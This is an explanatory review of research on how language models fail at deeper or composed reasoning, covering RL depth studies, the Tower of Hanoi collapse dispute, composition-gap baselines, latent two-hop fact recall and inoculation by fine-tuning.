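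RL again improved accuracy on the familiar problems, by 56 points for matrix rank. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy stayed close to zero in most of the seven settings. One setting gained 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on its simplest problems.

A score that stays near zero reveals little about the effect of training, since the untuned model couldn't do the task and its score had almost no room to fall. Matrix rank is more informative because the untuned model solved 70% of the unconventional rank problems, and RL on conventional ones lowered that by 30 percentage points. Sun and colleagues suggest that training entrenched the practised method, which is plausible but rests on one setting out of seven.

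### Length and depth in models trained from scratch

To be sure of what a model saw in pretraining, some researchers train small models from scratch on data that they generate themselves.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The model writes the result of each operation as its chain of thought. In one experiment, models trained only on four-letter strings solved every new four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters.

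Accumulated errors can't explain this, because shorter strings should be easier. Zhao and colleagues measured how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, as a share of the string's length. The average was 0.20 for five-letter strings and 0.33 for six-letter strings. A four-letter answer needs at least one insertion to match a five-letter string (1/5 = 0.20) and at least two to match a six-letter string (2/6 = 0.33), so the answers were about as close as four-letter answers can be. The models had apparently learned the operations, but also that every answer has four letters. Accuracy improved when the training format included text of varying lengths.

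The number of steps had a similar effect on larger models. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on two-step problems, both models solved all the new two-step problems, none of the one-step problems and at most 0.3% of the three-step problems. The failure on one-step problems is the clearest sign that the models had learned a fixed routine.

Small models also failed on new combinations of familiar operations. One model was trained on every ordered pair of operations except two moves in a row. When tested on that pair, it got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer right 0.01% of the time. In training, a replacement had always followed an initial move, so the model may have learned to expect one.

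Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of their tests are too harsh to support such a general claim. The most extreme ones require the model to carry out an operation that never appeared in training, which nobody could do from the operation's label alone. The model learned the new operations quickly when given a tiny amount of data on them, about 0.015% in one experiment.

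Their theoretical argument doesn't predict failure either. It says that, apart from a small sampling term,

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2B × TV

Here B is the largest possible error, and TV (total variation distance) measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If every test problem is longer than every training problem, TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. No error can be that large, so the inequality is true of any model, including one that makes no mistakes.

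### Whether RL can extend depth

Two other studies tested whether RL can teach a model to solve problems with more steps than those in its pretraining data, with apparently opposite results. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on one-step and two-step problems using letter strings much like those in the mirage study. Accuracy on three-step problems stayed at 0% after GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy only if the pretraining data had included some three-step problems, and the gain grew from 8 to 39 points as their share rose from 2.5% to 33.3%. Similarly, models pretrained on strings of five and six characters stayed at 0% on seven-character strings after GRPO unless pretraining had included some.

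Ni and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly with probability Q before RL. If RL finds the best compromise between earning rewards and staying close to the original model, the probability afterwards is

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

where a is larger the further the training allows the model to move. With a = 20, a probability of 50% becomes 95%, 1% becomes 17%, and 0.01% becomes just 0.2%. If Q is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

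Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, got a more encouraging result. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on others, so that they could set the exact number of operations. They trained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right too. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

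RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which appeared in neither stage of training. The largest gain on problems beyond the pretraining range was 42 points. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made the first attempt more reliable but didn't raise pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities if the training problems are slightly too hard for it. If they are far too hard, the model almost never produces a right answer to reward.

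| | Ni and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 45 million parameters | 100 million parameters |
| Depth in pretraining | 1–2 steps | 2–10 operations |
| RL examples | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Success at the next depth before RL | 0% | Some, within 128 attempts |
| After RL at the next depth | Still 0% | Higher, including on deeper problems |

The two results are compatible because, in both studies, RL strengthened solutions that the model already sometimes found but couldn't supply any that it never found. The range of depths in pretraining probably matters as well. A model that has seen only one and two steps can learn them as two separate routines, whereas nine different depths favor learning to continue until the problem is finished.

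The formula treats each problem separately, so it does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues found. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewards on problems with 12 operations can change how it handles problems with 16. The 3% accuracy at level 5 of OMEGA's GCD problems is more puzzling, because the model sometimes found the answer and practised on levels 1 to 4, yet didn't improve. But it trained on only 1,000 problems, which may have been too few.

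Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed amount of compute. Adding ordinary supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before RL improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over RL alone. A developer who wants to know whether a depth limit comes from the model or the training method should therefore try more than one method.

### What small models reveal about large ones

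Results from these small models may not carry over to large ones. A model trained only on four-letter puzzles has no way to learn that strings can have five letters, while a large pretrained model's training data includes many lists, loops and procedures of varying length.

This background doesn't always help. Training on only two-step problems made LLaMA and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters fail on one-step problems. Similarly, training on a single fixed rule in the card game and Sokoban taught models to ignore the rule in the prompt. These failures are a reason to be wary of narrow fine-tuning data, but they are much weaker evidence about large models that have had no such training. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on easy problems can also improve its performance on harder ones, as the 53-point gain on harder Zebra puzzles shows.

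A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune the same large models on one, two and four steps, then test them on three and five. If a model succeeds on three steps but fails on five, that would suggest it can fill gaps in its training range but can't go beyond it.

### Tower of Hanoi and the claim of collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a much broader conclusion from tests of harder instances. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave four kinds of puzzle to models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well short of their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

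The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other N − 1 disks out of the way, and afterwards move them all again. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which makes the minimum

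2ᴺ − 1

The models had to list every move. With a constant chance of error per move, their accuracy would be:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would appear to collapse at around eight disks when its results are plotted against the number of disks, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. A sudden collapse therefore does not prove that a model lacks the method.

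However, the errors don't fit a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that rate, it should have solved most eight-disk puzzles, but the models' accuracy was already collapsing at seven or eight disks. Their first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40. The first 63 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the solution to a six-disk puzzle, so a model that can solve six disks should get at least that far. With ten disks, Claude made over 100 correct moves, but with 12 it went wrong before move 50. Something about the larger puzzles made the models worse at moves they could make in smaller ones.

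### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Each move in a solution takes about ten tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for a 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (about 82,000). Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so a hard token limit can't explain why the models failed at eight disks.

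Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites a reply in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some incomplete lists of moves, but not an illegal move at move 40. An evaluator should therefore count answers that stop early separately from answers that break the rules.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials, which shows that the models could produce the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and probably appeared in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. In their own experiments, including the method in the prompt hardly improved accuracy. Together, the two results suggest that the models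 failed mainly because they had trouble carrying out a long procedure, and much less because they didn't know it.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the errors by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It failed completely at eight disks, compared with solving 18.2% with sampling, so unlucky sampling isn't the main cause. Accumulated errors could still be, because a model that always picks its most likely next token can be wrong at some steps.

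Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

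Splitting up the answer removes the length limit, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right. It also requires the model to work out from the disks alone how far the solution has progressed. The evaluator could separate these effects by starting the model from random points along a correct solution and scoring each reply separately. If accuracy on the next few moves were the same with five disks as with ten, accumulated errors would explain the collapse.

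The worst flaw was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. When the boat has three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original tests included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the tests to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

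When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and four seats. It also had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, so the early failures were specific to particular models. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats. Four seats are easier because they allow a simple routine, in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the other pairs across one at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Neither the number of objects nor the length of the answer reliably measures difficulty, so an evaluator who tests harder instances should use a solver to check that each one has a solution and is in fact harder.

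All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. Newer models may also have trained on the published puzzles and the arguments about them. Anyone repeating the test should use less familiar versions, such as a Tower of Hanoi that starts with the disks spread over all three pegs.

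## Combining steps that were learned separately

A problem can also be hard because it needs two skills that the model practised separately. In the OMEGA tests, RL greatly improved many single skills but only slightly improved performance on most combinations of them. Before attributing a failure to the combination, the evaluator has to work out how often the model would solve the whole problem if combining the skills added no difficulty.

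### Chained school problems

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In the first question of one pair, the world has 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The first answer, X, is the number of female Scottish unicorns, which is 6. In the second question, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches, a quarter of what Zack's holds, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

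Let S₁ be the model's accuracy on the first questions alone, S₂ its accuracy on the second questions alone with the value of X filled in, and S_comp its accuracy on the chained pairs. If errors on the two questions are independent, the model should solve a share S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The composition gap is the difference between what it does and what this predicts:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

Suppose a model solves 90% of the first questions and 80% of the second. It should solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pairs. If it solves only 60%, Δ is −0.12, a shortfall of 12 points. Comparing 60% with the 80% for the second questions would overstate the problem, because 8 points of that 20-point gap come from ordinary mistakes on the first question.

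Hosseini and colleagues built 1,200 pairs and chose numbers so that each new answer was a positive whole number not far from the old one, which kept the arithmetic about as hard as before. Most of the models they tested fell short of the prediction. In four families of models, the cheaper version fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the expensive one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of a set of much harder competition problems but less than 60% of the pairs.

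They also fine-tuned Gemma2 27B on GSM8K's training problems. For the first 100 steps, accuracy rose on both single and chained problems. By step 400 it had risen further on the single problems but fallen on the chained ones, so a developer who watched only the GSM8K score would have trained for too long.

Most models did about as well on the modified second questions as on the originals, so memorised test questions don't explain the gaps. Some models got the first question wrong more often when another followed it, typically by overlooking a detail such as "each" or "per month". Others answered the first question correctly but then did worse on the second than when it was asked alone. Placing both questions in the prompt did little harm when the second didn't need the first one's answer, which suggests that using the answer was the difficult part. All these models are now old, so the sizes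 of their gaps are weak evidence about current models.

### Getting the baseline right

The product S₁ × S₂ is the right prediction only if hard first questions are no more likely than easy ones to come with hard second questions. In general,

average of p₁p₂ = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's chances of solving the two steps of a given pair. Suppose a model solves half of the questions in each set 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. Its average is 80% on both steps, so the product is always 64%. If joining the steps adds no difficulty, its accuracy on the pairs still depends on who gets paired with whom:

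| Pairing | Accuracy on pairs | Product | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy with easy, hard with hard | 66% | 64% | +2 points |
| At random | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Easy with hard | 62% | 64% | −2 points |

If the model's chances of getting easy and hard steps right were 100% and 40% instead of 95% and 65%, pairing easy steps with easy ones and hard steps with hard ones would raise accuracy 9 points above the product of the separate accuracies. That could hide a composition failure of the same size. This is a practical concern because two steps about the same obscure subject are quite likely to both be hard.

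A safer baseline is the share of pairs for which the model gets both steps right when it tries them separately. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, calculated it for Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions. Their models averaged 69% on each step, which gives a product of 48%, but they got both steps right for 53% of the questions. They answered 52% of the combined questions correctly. By the product they seem to combine facts better than expected, and by the paired count they have almost no gap. (Averaging over strong and weak models accounts for part of the difference between the baselines.)

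The paired count works for averages, but it can't identify which individual failures came from trouble combining steps. A model with an 80% chance of getting each step right and no trouble combining them would fail 36% of two-step problems. In separate runs, it would get both steps right on 64% of the problems it had failed. Those cases would be labeled "knew both parts, failed the whole", even though the model failed them through chance errors on single steps.

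Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, reduce this problem by asking about each fact in several paraphrases. They count a failure on the combined question only if the model answered all the paraphrases consistently and got each sub-question right. Requiring consistency removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check, depending on the model.

Merely sharing a prompt can lower accuracy too. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected tasks that a model had solved three times out of three, then put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points compared with fresh runs on single questions. The models they studied wrote less reasoning per task as the number of tasks k grew, by a factor of roughly

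k^m

with a median m of −0.54 across models and datasets. Two tasks would each get about 69% of their usual reasoning, and ten would get 29%. Tasks that normally needed long reasoning suffered most, and tasks that needed little hardly suffered at all.

Having to answer two questions in one prompt probably lowers a strong model's score only slightly, since Claude Opus 5 lost only about one point with six questions per prompt. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 25.5 points in the same test. An easy control for a two-step problem is to put the same two questions in one prompt without linking them.

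### Common sense and arithmetic

Alazraki and colleagues designed their own benchmark, AgentCoMa, around combinations of two different kinds of reasoning. Experts wrote 260 tasks, each with a choice that requires common sense followed by a single arithmetic operation. In one, you are cleaning a kitchen with a tiled floor of 3.5 by 4 metres and a bedroom with a carpet of 4.5 by 5 metres, and have to say how many square metres you mop. The answer is 14. (A model that answers 36.5 has mopped the carpet.)

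Every task also comes as two separate questions, one for the choice alone and one for the arithmetic with the choice given. Across 61 models, the median accuracy was above 85% on each question and nearly 75% when both had to be answered correctly, but only 42% on the full task. The table shows results for some of the models examined in detail and for people with no special training.

| | Both steps right separately | Full task |
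|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama3.3 70B | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| People | 78.9% | 82.8% |

People got the full tasks right slightly more often than they got both parts right, which rules out the simplest objection, that the full tasks are ambiguous or much harder than their parts. The 4-point difference is probably because different people answered the separate questions, so one person's careless mistake was enough to make a pair count as wrong. With one answer to each of 180 test questions, it could also be chance. The models, by contrast, lost 17 to 35 points, as the table shows.

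Extra text in the prompt explains little of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense questions, most models did worse, but their scores fell much less than on the full tasks. The same models had a gap of less than one point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic.

Alazraki and colleagues think the models treat the full task as a maths problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal units that mattered most for the full tasks overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic questions but by only 3% with those for the commonsense questions. They ran this analysis on only two models, and it can't show whether the missing activity caused the errors or accompanied them.

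A simpler possibility is that a model can combine the steps but may not notice that the full task involves a choice, which the separate commonsense question asks for directly. Other ways of prompting the models to break up the question didn't help much, which is somewhat against this explanation. Adding a plain reminder to each full task, such as "first decide which floors you can mop", would test it properly.

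### Two invented facts

A model that uses a chain of thought can write down the intermediate result and then use it. Without one, it has to find and use that result internally, which researchers call latent two-hop reasoning. This is hard to test with real facts because the final answer may have appeared in the pretraining data.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

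They split the triplets into two groups. For 450 of them, the fine-tuning data contained both single facts and the two-step question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. This gave the model a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the two-step questions formed the test. With 30 wordings of everything, the training set had

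450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

question-and-answer pairs. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on it.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step, so they had learned the facts in a usable form. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also checked the probability that the two open models gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city picked from another question, so the models weren't narrowly missing the answer.

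One possible explanation is that the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. By the time it has found Hay, it has already passed the layer where it could look up Hay's birthplace. But if fine-tuning stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this can't explain accuracy near zero. Training the first facts into lower layers and the second into higher ones didn't help. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

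Three changes to the set-up did produce successes:

- When both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-step questions without a chain of thought.
- It also answered some without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts about ten other triplets.
- When only the first fact was invented and the second was real, it got about 20% right. For instance, it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala and could then name Scala's creator.

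The last result is the best evidence of latent reasoning, because no text could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator. But this reasoning is far from reliable. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Multiplying these rates predicts an accuracy of roughly 64%, but the actual accuracy was about 44 points lower.

The same-document result is more doubtful. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. It would then give the right answer without looking up Hay.

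They draw two warnings from these experiments. A model can answer questions about real facts without combining them, because it may have memorised the answer or seen the two facts side by side. Failure on invented facts can also be misleading, since fine-tuning on artificial statements may not teach a model facts the way pretraining does. From the first experiment alone, they would have concluded that language models can't combine facts internally at all, which the Scala questions show is false.

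### Real facts and shortcuts

A test question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model could also guess this because she is American. To limit such guesses, an evaluator can discard questions whose subject and answer often appear together in text, or ask for connections that nobody is likely to have written down.

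*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, takes the second approach. One of its questions is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. With no chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. Developers have since replaced both models, but even these scores are far too high to be consistent with the idea that models can't combine facts this way.

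Yu and colleagues cite an earlier test, designed to exclude shortcuts, in which success varied dramatically with the type of entity, even when the model knew the individual facts. An evaluator who used only countries as the intermediate step could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same model than one who used only years.

Every fact can combine with many others, so testing all the combinations is rarely possible. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the geometry of a model's internal representations to try to predict which combinations will fail. One experiment combined facts with the language of the answer, because a model may answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. With 1,000 facts and 20 languages, there would be 20,000 combinations. The predictions identified difficult test questions for each language.

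### What the training text has to contain

Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out why some facts combine and others don't. One, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026), used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text included single facts about everyone, but it included two-step statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend, for only one group. The study then fine-tuned the models on two-step questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on everyone else.

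| Two-step statements in pretraining | Accuracy, exposed people | Accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Not naming the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The models recalled 75–89% of the single facts about the unexposed people in these three conditions, so missing knowledge can't explain scores of 1–2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can combine facts without a chain of thought only if they were exposed to combined facts during pretraining.

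The successes may not involve much combining, though. A sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to the test question. The model could have memorised that answer and learned from fine-tuning how to give it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations with particular people instead of a reusable method. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2% even for the exposed people, which supports this explanation.

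In October, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reported an exception to the supposed requirement. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-like model on about 4,000 facts linking 200 abstract entities. The two-step training examples used only 95% of these facts. At first, the model could combine those facts but failed almost completely on the other 5%, as in the June study.

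The researchers suspected that the model failed because of where the relation appears in the text. In a single fact, the relation comes second, but in a two-step question, the second relation comes third, after the starting entity and the first relation. So they showed the model every fact again with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to third place. After very long training, the model also learned to combine the held-out facts with complete success, although it had seen no two-step examples about them.

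Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the recipe. Repeating only the held-out facts in the new format didn't work, because nothing connected that format to the two-step examples. Repeating only some of the held-out facts partly worked. Without any two-step examples, the model couldn't combine even the facts in the large group. Apparently it needed examples of combining some facts, plus a shared format that let it treat the other facts the same way.

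The model is tiny and has an artificial vocabulary, so the placeholder trick may not work on ordinary text. Still, the experiment shows that the June result doesn't hold for all models of this type. When a fine-tuned model fails to combine new facts, this suggests checking how the fine-tuning data present them before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

The amount of pretraining probably matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in each of those years, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest model's slight advantage. In the tests by Balesni and colleagues,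 Llama 3 8B answered some two-step questions from facts in the prompt. It is the same size as the largest of these models but had far more pretraining.

### Supplying the intermediate answers

If a model has the right answer to every earlier step and still fails, mistakes in those steps can't be the reason. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to 354 maths problems, which GPT-5.4 Thinking broke into intermediate results, or milestones. Six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters each made eight attempts at every milestone alone. They also made eight attempts at each full problem under each of three conditions: with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with the list and all the correct answers to it.

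Wang and colleagues recorded a composition gap when a model solved every milestone at least once but never solved the full problem, no matter what help it received. This happened on 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, and was the most common type of failure for all six models.

These percentages come from a set built to contain such failures. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that one 8-billion-parameter model failed eight times out of eight while solving all the milestones. The milestones also exclude the final step, which Wang and colleagues neither tested nor showed to the models because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that couldn't do the last step would therefore appear to have a composition gap.

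Faulty grading inflated the numbers further. GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and attributed 22–29% of each model's to the grading program or the reference answers. Without them, the composition gap covers 24–37% of the problems. This correction is rough, since GPT-5.5 and the human reviewers often disagreed about which problems were faulty. Two of the researchers also examined 100 problems that one of the 8-billion-parameter models had never solved:

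| Main cause of the failure | Problems |
|---|---|
| The milestones left out a necessary step | 50 |
| The reference answer was wrong, garbled or ambiguous | 26 |
| The model failed to combine the steps | 18 |
| The problem was too hard for the model | 5 |
| A milestone made no sense on its own | 1 |

That model left 189 of the 354 problems unsolved. If the sample is representative, the model failed to combine the steps in about 34 of them, or 10% of the whole set, compared with the 47% originally recorded. The reviewers resolved their disagreements in favour of other explanations, so 10% may be too low. On the other hand, in new runs the same model solved 11 of the 18 at least once, 6 of them without help.

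Wang and colleagues then gave the 18 problems and all the milestone answers to another model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, and graded its work by hand. It solved 16 at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 problems had faulty reference answers that both reviewers had missed. Some of the milestone answers were also wrong for one of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved.

The other is a convincing composition failure. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts and was given the correct answers to both, yet failed the full problem eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts, so the milestones were sufficient to solve the problem. This one clear case proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't support a rate anywhere near 33–48%.

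A small test on programming problems avoided the worst of these faults. The milestones were short functions, and the researchers accepted them only if a complete program that used them passed the problem's tests. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5% of its attempts without help, 41.2% with descriptions of the functions and 88.8% with the functions themselves. With the functions, it solved all ten problems at least once, so there was no composition gap. Ten problems are too few to generalise from, but evaluators should likewise confirm that the final answer can be reached from the intermediate ones before they attribute a failure to the model.

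### Training a model to combine facts

Yu and colleagues test the model on the dates of historical events, for example by having it put several events in order. Each question requires 2 to 11 facts, and they count a failure only if the model passed the checks on every fact. They reviewed 251 such failures and judged that 28% were due to scoring or format.

Many of the remaining failures came from too little written reasoning. The standard prompt allowed only one to four sentences before the answer. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had failed before, and its failure rate on ordering events fell to 4%. If an evaluator sets a tight length limit, most of the failures they measure may come from that limit.

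They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four facts, using three methods on the same data. The table gives failure rates on four-fact questions.

| Training | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| SFT on the answers | 63.8% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 76.9% |
| RL (GRPO) | 24.5% |

The models' knowledge of the individual facts hardly changed, so RL must have improved how they used those facts. Yu and colleagues also conclude that SFT on written reasoning can damage a model's ability to combine facts. Their evidence is weak, because the untrained model's rate comes from only 53 questions, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance.

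Longer RL training on questions with two, four and six facts cut the failure rate on six-fact questions from 78.9% to 27.9%, but the rate on eight-fact questions fell only from 81.1% to 71.9%. If the trained model made errors at a constant rate per fact, it would fail about 35% of the eight-fact questions. Adding eight-fact questions to the training data lowered the failure rate on them to 36.0%.

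## Training on some of the failed items to find the cause

Training can also help explain why a model fails. An evaluator trains the model on a few of the items it got wrong, then checks whether it improves on the others.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, named this method after vaccination because it exposes the model to a small amount of the data it fails on. The method is unrelated to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in which researchers add requests for bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model doesn't adopt that behaviour in general.

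The evaluator starts with a model that does well on its original test and badly on a targeted set. They continue training it on a small part of the targeted set, then run it on the rest of that set and on the original test again. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Score on the targeted test | Score on the original test | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety |
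| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because one contains a shortcut that the other lacks |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applied the method to five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues and to the SQuAD paragraphs with a misleading sentence added. All the models predate large pretrained language models, and none was fine-tuned on more than 1,000 targeted examples.

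The word overlap and negation tests add a phrase such as "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis. For ESIM, one of two inference models, training on 100 of these examples closed over 90% of the gap without harming performance on the original test. Training hardly improved performance on spelling errors or very long premises. On numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM, but its accuracy on the original test fell substantially. On the altered SQuAD paragraphs, training on 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap for one model but lowered its performance on ordinary SQuAD by 7%.

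The model could recover on the word overlap test just by learning to ignore the added phrase, which is the same in every item. It might still predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge", so recovery doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on word overlap.

### Three rules that replace arithmetic

A model is unlikely to learn numerical reasoning from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to pass that test and found three rules that involve no arithmetic:

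| Where "more than" or "less than" appears | Answer given by the rule | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | | 7,596 | 6,233 (82%) |

In one item, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750 pounds. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the second rule gives the label "neutral". Such exceptions are rare enough that a model can score well without comparing numbers.

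The rules could also explain the worse performance on the original test. Most ordinary sentence pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that had learned the first rule would call far too many of them contradictions. This problem couldn't show up on the held-out numerical items, because Liu and colleagues had split the set at random and the same rules worked on both parts.

### Quick recovery

Even without such obvious rules, a random or template-based split can make a narrow repair look general. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) built a numerical set from 30 sentence templates. One premise was "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years", and the hypotheses changed the number or the comparison. A BERT model trained on MNLI got 40% right. After about 10,000 targeted examples, it did well even on unseen templates. By the 2019 method, that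 result would mean that the original training data caused the failure.

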